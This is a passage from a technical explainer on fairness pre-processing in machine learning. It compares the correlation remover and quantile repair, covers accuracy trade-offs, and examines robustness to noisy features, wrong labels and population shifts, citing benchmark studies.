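Ferry and colleagues used this version against models trained with Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover, which does not target any particular level of fairness. They tried two attackers, one of whom also used the model's predictions to make the first guess:

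| Dataset | First attacker, before and after correction | Attacker who also used predictions, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.8% and 82.8% | 80.6% and 82.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 86.1% and 86.3% | 86.0% and 87.2% |
| ACSIncome | 69.0% and 70.4% | 68.5% and 76.3% |

Most of these gains are small, and most of the attackers' success came from ordinary proxies in the original features. Access to the transformed features would be much riskier. If an organisation repairs its records, deletes S and shares the result, every recipient may be able to recover S.

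## What the transformation costs in accuracy

Repairing the features usually makes a model less accurate, and part of the loss can be unavoidable. If two groups have different rates of good outcomes, a model that selects both groups at the same rate must make mistakes, however informative its features are.

### A lower bound on errors

Suppose a share π of a group has good outcomes, and a model gives favourable decisions to a share *q*. If *q* is larger than π, at least *q* − π of the group get a favourable decision despite a bad outcome. If *q* is smaller, at least π − *q* miss out despite a good outcome. Either way, the group's error rate is at least the distance between *q* and π. Demographic parity means that both groups have the same *q*, and the distances from *q* to the two outcome rates add up to at least the distance between those rates. Therefore

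error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |outcome rate in A − outcome rate in B|

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* and tested its implications on Adult. In their version of the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, so the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 19.7 percentage points, and at least one of them must be about 10% or more.

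Even a model that knew everyone's income would have to make these errors to achieve parity. The overall error rate would depend on the share it selected, because 67% of the people in the data are men:

| Share of each group predicted to have a high income | Errors among men | Errors among women | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 19.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| 21.2% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 31.0% | 0% | 19.7% | 6.4% |

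The most accurate option puts every error on women, because they are the smaller group. Each error is a prediction of high income for a woman who doesn't have one. That would help her if the prediction led to a job interview, but it could hurt her if it led to a loan she couldn't repay.

Zhao and Gordon show that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap in their outcome rates minus the gap in their selection rates. Partial repair lowers this minimum because it leaves some of the gap in selection rates. On Adult, leaving a 10-point gap lowers the minimum from 19.7 points to 9.7.

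A similar bound applies to squared error for numerical predictions. If the groups' average outcomes differ by *g* but their average predictions are equal, the mean squared error is at least *p*(1 − *p*)*g*², where *p* is the share of people in group B. In the earlier pay example, *g* is $10,000 and the groups are equally large, so the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is at least $5,000. The regression trained on the correlation remover's output achieves exactly this minimum, predicting $5,000 too much for everyone in group A and $5,000 too little for everyone in group B. Deleting S without repairing experience reduces the typical error to only about $1,900 but leaves a $7,600 gap between the groups' average predictions.

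### Where the cost comes from in practice

Real models make so many errors that the bound may not force any loss of accuracy. On Adult, Zhao and Gordon's ordinary neural network was wrong about 19.5% of men and 8.0% of women. These rates add up to 27.5 points, well above the bound's minimum of 19.7.

Parity still tends to reduce accuracy, because the model must sometimes predict the less likely outcome. Suppose a model accurately estimates each person's probability of having a high income. It makes the fewest errors if it predicts "high" only for people above 50%. To bring the rates of "high" predictions for men and women closer together, it has to predict "high" for some women below 50%, or "low" for some men above it. Switching a prediction to "high" raises the chance of an error only from 45% to 55% for a woman at 45%, but from 20% to 80% for a woman at 20%.

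If many people are close to the cutoff, the first reductions in disparity lower accuracy only slightly, and later ones lower it more. How quickly the loss grows depends on how many people have uncertain predictions.

### When the recorded outcomes are unfair

All these calculations count a disagreement with the recorded outcome as an error, even if the records reflect discrimination.

Suppose that two groups each have 100 employees, 30 of whom deserve a promotion. A prejudiced manager promotes all 30 in group A but only 15 of the 30 in group B. A model that selects exactly the deserving employees satisfies demographic parity, but it is wrong about 15% of group B when measured against the manager's decisions. A model that copies the manager scores higher, with perfect measured accuracy, even though it passes over 15 people who deserve a promotion.

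Feldman and colleagues measure accuracy against recorded outcomes because they have nothing better, but they accept that these outcomes may be flawed. The firefighters' exam results in *Ricci*, for example, may not perfectly measure who would do the job well.

This argument applies only where we have reason to think the records are wrong. The Adult dataset records whether someone earned more than $50,000, and a wrong prediction of that is a real error even if unfair pay caused the difference. The argument becomes relevant when someone uses income as a stand-in for something else, such as the value of a person's work. Even then, a loss of accuracy can be harmful, because a repair can discard useful information while removing the effects of prejudice. The accuracy figure alone does not distinguish between the two.

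### Reading a curve over repair strengths

Because accuracy falls unevenly as repair strength increases, researchers often train a model at several strengths and plot accuracy against disparity. Zhao and Gordon's experiment is a small example. They trained a second network to predict gender from the first network's internal features, and penalised the first network when the predictions were accurate. This method differs from the correlation remover and quantile repair, but a larger penalty plays the same role as a higher repair strength.

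| Penalty | Overall error | Gap between men and women in predicted high incomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

Raising the penalty from zero to 5 reduces the gap by 15.7 points and accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising it from 5 to 50 reduces the gap by another 0.4 points and accuracy by another 3.5. Someone who tested only the highest penalty would conclude that fairness on Adult requires giving up 4.4 points of accuracy, even though a penalty of 5 achieves almost the same fairness with about a fifth of that loss.

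A setting is clearly inferior if another has both a lower error and a smaller gap, but it can also be inferior to a mixture of two others. Suppose we use the model without a penalty for a random half of the people and the model with a penalty of 5 for the rest. The expected error is about 16.2% and the expected gap about 11.1 points, which is as good as a penalty of 1. Because such mixtures are possible, the best achievable curve between two points is never worse than the straight line joining them. Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, prove this for their versions of pre-processing and post-processing, in which the lowest achievable discrimination is a convex function of the error allowed.

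The same repair strength can have very different effects in two methods, so it makes more sense to compare their accuracy at equal disparity than at equal strength. Picking the best of ten settings and reporting its results on the same data will make a method look better than it is, so users should choose the strength on one set of data and report the results on another.

A curve that shows no loss of accuracy can be a warning sign. When Kenfack and colleagues used the correlation remover at full strength on ACSIncome, accuracy rose slightly, but so did disparity, because the transformed features revealed group membership.

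### Quantile repair on Adult and German Credit

Feldman and colleagues measured the accuracy lost to quantile repair on Adult, German Credit and the *Ricci* exam results. They compared each original dataset with 20 repaired versions, made by applying geometric and combinatorial repair at ten strengths each, from 0.1 to 1. They repaired the features by gender on Adult and by age on German Credit, dividing applicants at 25. They used logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each outcome.

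The main accuracy measure, called utility, is one minus the balanced error rate for predicting the outcome. It averages the share of good outcomes and the share of bad outcomes that the model predicts correctly. Plain accuracy can make a useless model look good. On the Adult dataset, a model that predicts a low income for everyone has an accuracy of 76% but a utility of only 50%.

All three original datasets failed the 80% rule, and repair could bring each above the threshold. With the support vector machine, full repair reduced utility from about 74% to 72% on Adult and from about 72% to 50% on German Credit, which is no better than guessing. Some partial repairs overshot, giving the disadvantaged group the higher selection rate. A disparate impact ratio of 1.2 is therefore not an improvement on a ratio of 1, at which both groups are selected at the same rate.

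Repairing the Adult dataset for race and gender together reduced accuracy about as much as the separate repair with the larger loss, rather than by the sum of the two losses. Feldman and colleagues attribute this partly to the dataset's size, which left enough people in each combination of race and gender.

Other methods have reduced accuracy by similar amounts on Adult. In *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026), enforcing parity during training cut the gap in selection rates from 18.5 points to 1.8 and lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 81.7%, but the paper's measure of unequal error rates almost doubled, from 0.140 to 0.269. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) tests a different pre-processing method, which tunes correlations in the data. With logistic regression, the gap fell from 17 points to 6 and accuracy fell from 82% to 81%. Boosted trees also lost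 about one point of accuracy. A loss of one or two points therefore seems typical for Adult, although the studies prepared the data differently.

The 2-point loss for quantile repair doesn't include the effect of leaving out unordered categories such as occupation, because the unrepaired data lacked them too. A model that could use those columns might have started from a higher utility, and so could have lost more.

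### Why German Credit lost so much more

Feldman and colleagues suspect that the difference between the two datasets is inherent in the recorded credit decisions, and earlier fairness methods also lost accuracy on German Credit. But repair seems unlikely to destroy all the useful information, because quantile repair preserves the order of people within each age group. If a longer credit history predicts repayment among people over 25, for example, it should still do so after repair. Repair alone would cause a fall to 50% only if the features were useful solely because they distinguished younger applicants from older ones.

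Sampling error in the test data is also too small to explain the fall. The test data, a third of German Credit, contains roughly 100 bad risks and 233 good ones. With samples that size, chance would typically move the measured utility by at most about 6 points either way.

A more plausible explanation is that the classifier failed to learn from the repaired data. It had fewer than 700 training records, and many of the dataset's features are coarse categories, which quantile repair handles badly because many people share the same value. A classifier that finds no usable pattern may give everyone the same answer, which produces a utility of exactly 50% and a disparate impact ratio of exactly 1, close to the results of full repair here. Feldman and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to cut Adult down to 1,000 people and see whether its utility collapses too.

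Cruz and Hardt decline to use German Credit because it is small, its records are old (1973 to 1975), and a coding problem makes it impossible to recover applicants' sex accurately. The coding problem doesn't affect an experiment on applicants' age, but the other two problems do. The Adult result, from almost 50 times as many people, is better evidence of how much quantile repair reduces accuracy.

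### A benchmark that measured the wrong thing

A more recent benchmark appears to show that quantile repair does nothing. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, introduce FairPrep, a framework for comparing pre-processing methods. They report these figures before and after quantile repair:

| Dataset | Disparate impact ratio, before and after | Difference in rates, before and after |
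|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.360 and 0.360 | −19.5 and −19.5 points |
| COMPAS | 0.788 and 0.788 | −13.5 and −13.5 points |
| German Credit | 0.897 and 0.897 | −7.5 and −7.5 points |

Oldfield and colleagues conclude that preserving ranks is not enough to correct entrenched disparities. But they calculated their figures from the recorded outcomes, which quantile repair does not change, so the ratio would have stayed at 0.360 even if every model trained on the repaired data had been perfectly fair.

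By the same measure, reweighing scores a perfect 1.000 on all three datasets. It does so by design, because it weights records differently to make the groups' weighted outcome rates equal. Neither result shows what happens to a model's predictions.

FairPrep can also train models on the repaired data and measure their accuracy and fairness at 99 cutoffs. But the paper reports these results only for the original and reweighed versions of Adult, so it provides no evidence about how much quantile repair reduces accuracy or whether it works.

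### The price of removing all information about S

Quantile repair and the correlation remover leave some information about S in the features. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when nearly all of it is removed. The study used neural networks that learn to transform each group's data so that the groups have almost the same joint distribution, which is also the aim of the joint repairs.

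The tests covered five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. For the results below, half of the positive outcomes in the group with the lower positive rate were first deleted, which widened the difference between the groups. The accuracy losses are therefore probably larger than they would be on the original data.

| Dataset | AUC, before and after | Gap in selection rates, before and after | Equalized odds gap, before and after |
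|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 and 0.79 | 0.40 and 0.04 | 0.28 and 0.40 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 and 0.71 | 0.30 and 0.01 | 0.05 and 0.31 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 and 0.67 | 0.43 and 0.05 | 0.20 and 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 and 0.68 | 0.07 and 0.01 | 0.08 and 0.14 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 and 0.64 | 0.21 and 0.02 | 0.15 and 0.11 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 0.84 and 0.83 | 0.15 and 0.01 | 0.10 and 0.05 |
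| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.85 and 0.84 | 0.13 and 0.01 | 0.09 and 0.05 |

The method nearly eliminated the gap in selection rates in every case, but the loss of accuracy varied greatly. In the X-ray tasks, before the transformation, a classifier could identify patients' sex almost perfectly from the model's internal features (AUC 0.98). Removing most of that information lowered predictive performance by only 0.01, presumably because little of it was needed to detect disease. In the Dutch census data, the information that identified the group was also important for predicting the outcome.

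Equalized odds got worse on four of the five tabular datasets, as expected when outcome rates differ between groups. It improved on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. These improvements were possible because the original models also violated equalized odds, and a parity method can reduce that violation even though it can't eliminate it.

Parikh and colleagues also tried a version that equalises the groups' distributions separately among people with the same outcome. On the tabular datasets, its AUC stayed within about 0.03 of the original. This suggests that most of the loss in the table comes from requiring the groups to look alike overall when their outcomes differ, rather than simply from passing the data through a complicated transformation.

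The Taiwan credit result suggests that full removal can reduce accuracy more than the size of the gap justifies. The original gap in selection rates was only 7 points, yet closing it reduced the AUC by as much as on COMPAS, where the gap was 21 points. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that making data fair without regard to the task can destroy more useful information than fair predictions require. It instead proposes designing the transformation for a particular prediction task. In tests with three kinds of regression model, this gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness across different degrees of repair. But whoever repairs the data must know what others will use them for, which removes part of the appeal of pre-processing.

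Parikh and colleagues found that weaker settings of their own method also gave a better balance. They suggest that some earlier studies reported benefits from removing demographic information because their methods left some of it in.

### Comparison with group-specific cutoffs

An organisation willing to use S to adjust each person's features could instead leave the features unchanged and apply a different cutoff to each group's scores. Cruz and Hardt compared the two approaches in the largest study of the correlation remover, which covered 11,000 models.

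They argue that earlier comparisons made two mistakes. One was that researchers often gave different fairness methods different underlying models, so a method could score higher because its model was better. Feldman and colleagues' comparison with earlier work may have this problem. They report higher accuracy than rival methods at every level of fairness, but before any repair their logistic regression was already much fairer and more accurate than the rivals' baseline. They suggest that giving equal weight to both outcomes may explain this difference.

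The other mistake is to compare methods at different levels of fairness. If one method has 80% accuracy with a 5-point gap in error rates and another has 78% with no gap, the numbers don't show which is better. Researchers usually made group-specific cutoffs meet equalized odds exactly, while allowing other methods to fall short. Exact equality can reduce accuracy a lot, because it may require the model to make some decisions at random.

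Cruz and Hardt trained boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression without any fairness method and with five different ones. Two were pre-processing methods: the correlation remover and learned fair representations, which replaces each record with a new one designed to hide S. The other three changed the training. Cruz and Hardt trained each of the 20 resulting combinations with 50 randomly chosen settings, for 1,000 models per test.

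They ran 11 such tests: five American Community Survey tasks with four racial groups, the same tasks with only Black and white people, and a medical survey. In each, they proceeded as follows:

1. For every model, find the group-specific cutoffs that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
2. Select the model with the highest accuracy.
3. Choose new cutoffs for that model's scores at each permitted level of unfairness, from none up to the level of the unrestricted model.
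4. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

In all 11 tests, this single model's curve matched or beat every other model's, within the margin of error. With boosted trees, the methods that changed the training gave better trade-offs than the two pre-processing methods, but they didn't beat the cutoffs either. Learned fair representations could reach high fairness, but they lost a lot of accuracy.

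The comparison is weaker evidence against the correlation remover than it first appears, because Cruz and Hardt measured only equalized odds, which the method does not target. The correlation remover brings groups' selection rates closer together, which can work against equalized odds when the groups' outcome rates differ.

There is still reason to expect separate cutoffs for each group to do well on demographic parity. Suppose an employer has decided what share of each group to select. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the employer makes the fewest errors by choosing the people with the highest probabilities in each group, which is what separate cutoffs do. No transformation of the features can improve on that. Cruz and Hardt cite a similar theorem that cutoffs are close to optimal for equalized odds if the scores are close to the best possible. In practice scores are imperfect,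 so how well the argument holds for demographic parity has to be tested separately.

The most accurate model used the correlation remover on two of the five main tasks and another fairness method on a third. Following Cruz and Hardt's advice to start from the most accurate model can therefore mean starting from one trained with a fairness method and then setting its cutoffs by group.

Khodadadian and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, pre-processing can match any post-processing method and sometimes beat it. This doesn't contradict Cruz and Hardt's result, because the theorem covers only post-processing that uses a person's group and the model's final prediction, not the underlying score. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone with an income above $50,000. To approve more people in group B, this kind of post-processing has to choose at random among those the model rejected.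 If one of them earns $49,000 and another $10,000, pre-processing can use that difference to raise only the first above the line. A group-specific cutoff can also approve the first without approving the second.

The designer of the pre-processor in the theorem also knows exactly which classifier will use the data and can optimise the changes for it, an advantage that the correlation remover and quantile repair lack. In the extreme case, the pre-processor replaces an applicant's record with that of someone the classifier always accepts, which amounts to accepting the applicant.

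*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026), a benchmark that includes quantile repair, also supports adjusting a trained model's predictions. It compared methods on four datasets with three kinds of classifier. Two of the three methods it found most reliable adjust predictions, and these tended to offer the best balance of accuracy and fairness. The third, reweighing, consistently reduced disparity but often measurably reduced accuracy too. Quantile repair was not among the three. However, the study focuses on artificial records generated with added noise to protect people's privacy, so its ranking may not carry over to models trained on the original data.

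## Noisy features, wrong labels and changed populations

An employer calculates a repair from one set of records and applies it to another. Most experiments draw both sets at random from the same dataset, so both contain the same kinds of error and describe the same population. In practice, new records may be less accurate than old ones, past decisions may have been unfair to one group, and the mix of applicants may change.

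### Random errors in the features

Suppose applicants misremember their years of experience, with errors that average zero and are unrelated to S. The errors make individual values less reliable, but they don't move either group's average. The correlation remover uses only the gap between the group averages, so the slope *b* and the repaired averages stay the same, apart from chance. A linear regression trained on the repaired features becomes less accurate but still gives both groups the same average prediction.

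That remains true if the errors are larger in one group, but a cutoff can then select the groups at different rates. Suppose repaired experience is normally distributed in both groups, with an average of 6 years and a standard deviation of 2. An employer who selects everyone above 9 years selects 6.7% of each group. If group B's records also contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard deviation of group B's values rises to 2.5, and the employer selects 11.5% of group B. The averages are still equal, but the disparate impact ratio is 0.58.

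Quantile repair can turn equal errors into unequal ones, because it stretches one group's values and compresses the other's. In the earlier test-score example, the repair multiplies each man's distance from the men's average by 1.5 and each woman's distance from the women's average by 0.75. If the scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 30 points, the repair increases that to 45 for men and reduces it to 22.5 for women. If a college fits the repair to clean scores but applies it to scores with these errors, the repaired scores have a standard deviation of about 87 for men and 78 for women, instead of 75 for both. At a cutoff of 625, 2.8% of women and 4.3% of men pass, a ratio of 0.64.

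The result depends on which scores contain the errors:

| Scores used for fitting | New scores | Women above 625 | Men above 625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Clean | Noisy | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| Noisy | Clean | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 3.3% | 3.3% |

If the data used to fit the repair and the new scores are equally noisy, the repair equalises the noisy scores as well as it would clean ones. The disparity comes from the mismatch in noise between the two sets, and it is largest for selective decisions. When the repair is fitted on clean data and applied to noisy new scores, a cutoff of 550 passes 17% of women and 20% of men, which satisfies the 80% rule.

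Noise can break quantile repair's guarantee, which makes it more fragile than the correlation remover, but its results here are still far more equal. The remover leaves women's scores twice as spread out as men's, and on the same noisy scores it would put 7.5% of women and 0.5% of men above 625.

### Errors that shift one group's values

Suppose an application form has no space for informal work, and so understates group A's experience by an average of two years. If the employer used this form when fitting the repair, the correlation remover removes this shortfall along with the rest of the gap between the groups. But if the employer introduces the form later, the stored repair does not account for it, and group A's repaired average is two years below group B's. Unlike random noise, this error doesn't average out over more people.

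### Errors injected into COMPAS

Islam and colleagues tested how errors in training data affect 18 variants of 13 fairness methods. Seven variants change the data before training, including quantile repair at full strength. Eight change the training itself, and three change the predictions. The researchers made three corrupted versions of the COMPAS training data:

- In one, they swapped people's ages with their numbers of prior convictions, so a 30-year-old with two convictions became a two-year-old with 30.
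- In another, they rescaled the numbers of convictions and added noise to the ages.
- In the third, they deleted values of race and of the recorded outcome, then filled the gaps with standard software.

The errors affected the records of 50% of African-American defendants and 10% of everyone else. For each method, the main results cover only the version that did the most damage.

Most methods that work before or during training lost 5 to 10% of their accuracy. Three lost only 2 to 4%, but had already given up a lot of accuracy for fairness. Methods aimed at demographic parity usually stayed within 5% of the fairness score they had achieved on clean data, while those aimed at equal error rates fell by 8 to 20%. Errors in age and convictions barely affected the fairness of the methods that adjust predictions, because those methods don't use the features, but errors in race and outcomes reduced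 their fairness scores by 5 to 10%.

Islam and colleagues suggest that the parity methods held up because their target, equal selection rates, stays the same whatever errors the data contain. Quantile repair had a further advantage in this experiment because the researchers used the AIF360 version, which computes a new repair for each dataset, and applied it to both the training and test data. Only the training data contained errors, so the errors could affect what the downstream model learned but not the repair of the test data. An employer who stored a repair fitted to corrupted records and applied it to new applicants would not have this protection.

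The study shows quantile repair's results under error only as bars in a chart, but it gives exact figures for clean data, using logistic regression as the downstream model:

| Dataset | Accuracy, before and after repair | Disparate impact ratio, before and after | Good outcomes correctly predicted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84% and 79% | 0.27 and 0.80 | 56% and 21% |
| COMPAS | 68% and 63% | 0.57 and 0.82 | 77% and 86% |
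| German Credit | 77% and 73% | 0.82 and 0.93 | 86% and 96% |

On COMPAS, a 5% fall in the ratio would take it from 0.82 to 0.78, just below the 80% line, so even a loss that looks small can change whether a model passes the rule.

Islam and colleagues conclude that methods used before or during training generalise poorly when the data contain errors, and fail to produce models that are fair for the target population. Their figures support this much better for methods that target error rates than for those that target parity. They also chose severe errors in a single dataset, to show where methods can behave unexpectedly rather than how they usually behave.

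The figures for logistic regression may not hold for other models either, because the results of pre-processing depend on the downstream model, and the researchers did not repeat the error experiment with other models. Their comparison of models on clean data used settings chosen for each model's accuracy without any fairness method, and they recommend choosing the settings again for the repaired data.

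### Artificial records with privacy noise

Some organisations share artificial records in place of real ones to protect people's privacy. The software that generates them can add noise to satisfy differential privacy, a condition that limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. Take two datasets that differ in only one person's record. For every set *O* of possible outputs, the condition requires

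P(output in *O*, from one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(output in *O*, from the other)

The number ε is called the privacy budget. At ε = 0.05, the two probabilities can differ by only about 5%. At ε = 10, one can be about 22,000 times the other, so the formal protection is weak. A smaller budget requires more noise.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi mainly used a generator called AIM. It selects informative combinations of columns, counts how often their values occur together, adds noise to the counts, and draws artificial records from a distribution that fits the noisy counts. The noise can therefore distort the relationships among the features, S and the outcome. The researchers trained models on artificial records at 12 privacy budgets from 0.05 to 20, repeated each experiment 20 times, and tested the models on real records.

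Across all the fairness methods, datasets and models, adding a fairness method to the artificial records reduced the gap in selection rates in 74% of about 21,000 comparisons. The average reduction was 8.8 percentage points. The gap in true-positive rates fell by an average of 11.9 points, but the gap in accuracy between groups grew by 2 points.

Quantile repair contributed little to these improvements. The study plots the results for quantile repair without giving separate averages, and they largely overlap with the results for artificial records without any fairness method. In some cases, quantile repair was slightly less accurate and less fair than an ordinary model trained on the original data. The researchers also generated data with known biases, such as historical and measurement bias. On these data, quantile repair was among the methods that helped in some settings but not reliably.

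Angelozzi and Arcolezi attribute the poor results to their data preparation, which did not meet the method's assumptions. They used the same preparation for every method to keep the comparison fair. They do not say which assumptions failed, but two problems stand out. In Adult, they grouped ages into five-year bands and weekly hours into 20-hour bands, which creates many ties. They also replaced each category with a whole number, which gives unordered features such as occupation a meaningless order.

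Privacy noise is less likely to be the main cause. If it were, quantile repair should have worked much better at large privacy budgets, which add little noise. But the researchers found that the benefits of pre-processing methods depended only weakly on the budget. So the benchmark is better evidence that quantile repair needs suitable data preparation than that it fails on noisy features.

### Wrong labels

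Neither the correlation remover nor quantile repair uses the recorded outcome Y, so wrong labels can distort the downstream model but not the repair.

Suppose a share *e* of yes-or-no labels are wrong, at random and equally often for everyone. A person whose true probability of a good outcome is *p* then has a good outcome recorded with probability

e + (1 − 2e) × *p*

If 20% of labels are wrong, a linear regression's weights shrink to 60% of their original size. But the model still ranks people in the same order, apart from chance variation, and anyone with a predicted probability above 50% stays above it. With enough training data, this kind of error changes few decisions.

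Errors concentrated in one group are more serious. In the promotion example, a prejudiced manager promotes all the deserving employees in group A but only half of those in group B. A model trained on unrepaired features can learn to copy this bias through proxies. If the employer first uses the correlation remover, a linear regression gives both groups the same average prediction whatever the labels are. Equal averages suit this example because the two groups contain equal numbers of deserving employees. If those numbers differed, equal averages would also remove a real difference.

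In *Fair-OBNC*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2024) tested several pre-processing methods on bank account applications with deliberately wrong labels. The task was to detect fraud, and S was whether an applicant was at least 50. They first shuffled the S column to remove any relationship with the outcome or the other features. They then made 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels wrong in the older group only. They trained boosted trees with 50 combinations of settings for each method, classified the riskiest 1% of applicants as fraudulent, and checked the results against the correct labels.

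Two of the methods target the features. One is a version of Feldman and colleagues' repair that gives each group the feature's overall distribution instead of the median distribution. The other deletes features whose correlation with S exceeds a threshold. Neither changed the results compared with no pre-processing.

The design made this outcome almost inevitable. After the shuffling, the features contained no information about S, and the researchers confirmed that classifiers could not predict S from them. A feature repair therefore had nothing to remove. Any consistent difference in how the models treated the two groups must have come from the S column itself, so deleting that column should have equalised the rates of fraud predictions, apart from chance differences.

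The disparity was large because only about 1% of applications are actually fraudulent. If 5% of the legitimate applications in the older group are mislabeled as fraud, that group's apparent fraud rate rises to about 6%. A model that has S as an input will then rank older people as much riskier.

The experiment therefore shows that repairing features does not correct labels, but it does not show whether repair can stop a model from learning biased labels through proxies. A test that left the natural relationship between S and the features intact would be more informative.

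Two of the four methods that dealt with the outcomes directly did better. One resampled the data to equalise the groups' outcome rates. The other, the researchers' own Fair-OBNC, corrected labels that a set of models flagged as suspicious, but only if the change brought the groups' outcome rates closer together. It increased their measure of demographic parity by 150% on average.

Even so, most of the wrong labels remained. With 20% noise among legitimate applications in the older group, about 90% of all labels would be correct without intervention, because the two groups are about the same size. After Fair-OBNC, 92.4% were correct. Much of the gain in parity therefore came from balancing outcome rates rather than from restoring individuals' true labels.

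The other two methods also changed labels, but with poor results. The method that Fair-OBNC builds on corrects suspicious labels without considering fairness, and it led to models that detected much less fraud. The other, called massaging, changes labels according to group. With any amount of noise, the resulting models flagged people from only one group, which brought the measure of demographic parity to zero, the worst possible value.

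### When the population changes

Suppose an employer fits the correlation remover when group A averages 4 years of experience and group B averages 8. If the groups are equally large, the stored repair will add two years to everyone in group A and subtract two from everyone in group B, whatever later applicants are like. The gap that remains is

gap among new applicants − gap at fitting

If experience is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 in both groups, and the employer selects everyone with a repaired value above 9, a changed gap has these effects:

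| New averages, A and B | Repaired averages, A and B | Selected, A and B | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 6 and 6 | 15.9% and 15.9% | 1 |
| 4 and 10 | 6 and 8 | 15.9% and 36.9% | 0.43 |
| 4 and 6 | 6 and 4 | 15.9% and 4.8% | 0.30 |

In the last row, the repair subtracts four years from group B relative to group A, although group B is now only two years ahead. An outdated repair still reduces the gap if the new gap is more than half the old one. If the new gap is smaller than that, the repair reverses it and makes it larger.

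Some population changes do no harm. If everyone gains a year of experience, the remover's output rises by a year in both groups. A change in the groups' relative sizes doesn't matter either, because the stored adjustments still bring both groups to the same average.

Quantile repair can fail even when both groups change by the same amount. Suppose the test becomes easier and everyone's score rises by 20 points. The stored repair turns this into 15 extra points for women and 30 for men. At a cutoff of 625, 3.6% of women and 5.5% of men now pass, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.66.

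### Sampling error

A repair can miss its target even if the population stays the same, because the employer estimates the gap from a limited sample. With *n* people in each group and a standard deviation of 3 years, the typical error in the estimated gap is

3 × √(2/n)

With 50 people per group, this error is 0.6 years, which can be enough to fail the 80% rule. If one group averages 6 years after the repair and the other 6.6, a cutoff of 9 selects 15.9% of the first group and 21.2% of the second. Checking the training data won't detect the problem, because the remover makes the gap in those data exactly zero.

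With 1,000 people per group, the typical error falls to 0.13 years. But if one group has 50 people and the other has 10,000, it is still 0.43 years, because the smaller group limits the precision. When Islam and colleagues varied the number of training records from Adult, most methods gave stable results with 1,000 or more. That total covers both groups, so it may not be enough when one group is a small minority.

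Quantile repair has to estimate each group's whole distribution, and the extremes are the hardest to estimate accurately. In a sample of 50 people from the same normal distribution, the group's average is typically off by about 0.4 years, but its 95th percentile is off by about 0.9. The repair is therefore least reliable for employers who select only a few people.

### Tests across time and place

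In *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the relationship between S and Y changes after training. They call this a correlation shift and measure it by the gap between the groups' outcome rates.

A correlation shift can also make a feature repair outdated. In the earlier loan example, 60% of group A and 30% of group B repay, and repayers score 10 points higher than defaulters in both groups, so group A's average score is 3 points higher. If group B's repayment rate later rises to 45%, that gap halves to 1.5 points. A correlation remover fitted to the old data would then put group B 1.5 points ahead, which is no better than leaving the scores alone. If the rate rises to 57%, the remover puts group B 2.7 points ahead, compared with a gap of 0.3 points without the repair.

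Roh and colleagues did not test feature repairs. They tested three methods that change a model's training, on data where the gap in outcome rates was half as large as in the training data. They also combined each method with reweighing, which removes the relationship between S and Y from the training data. Their own solution is to resample the training data until the gap in outcome rates matches the one expected after deployment, and then train the model. The table shows the largest difference between any group's selection rate and the overall rate, in percentage points:

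| Training method | Simulated data: alone, with reweighing, with matched data | COMPAS: alone, with reweighing, with matched data |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for unfairness | 3.8, 7.9 and 3.4 | 5.0, 6.8 and 3.7 |
| Adversary that predicts S | 3.2, 8.7 and 1.7 | 5.4, 9.2 and 4.5 |
| Adjusted training batches | 4.8, 5.5 and 0.3 | 3.8, 9.4 and 2.7 |

Without a fairness method, the figures were 17.3 points on the simulated data and 12.9 on COMPAS. The fairness methods therefore still helped after the shift, but matched data could reduce the disparities that remained. On COMPAS, the improvements from matching were small compared with the variation between runs. Reweighing made the results worse in all six comparisons, so removing more bias from the training data did not produce fairer predictions on the new data.

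Larger shifts made results worse. When the gap in outcome rates fell to a tenth of its original size in the simulated data, the method that adjusts training batches had a disparity of 10.8 points, compared with 0.3 points when the researchers matched the data first. They suspect the model was correcting for a different bias from the one in the new data. An outdated feature repair can overcorrect for the same reason.

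They also trained models on Adult, from the 1990s, and tested them on American Community Survey data from the 2010s, where the features had changed as well. Using 1,000 of the newer records, they estimated the gap between men's and women's high-income rates at 14.0 points, close to the true 14.7. Matching the training data to this estimate again gave better results than fair training alone. But the approach requires recent outcomes, which a lender may have to wait years to observe.

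In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), researchers trained models on data from 80,000 Californians, chose settings using three other states, and tested the models on 11 more, where 68% to 95% of residents were white. They set a limit on the difference in error rates between groups. A model trained to meet the limit exceeded it in all 11 states, and so did a model with adjusted predictions. The researchers' own method, STABLE, stayed closest to the limit, and its results varied least with the share of white residents.

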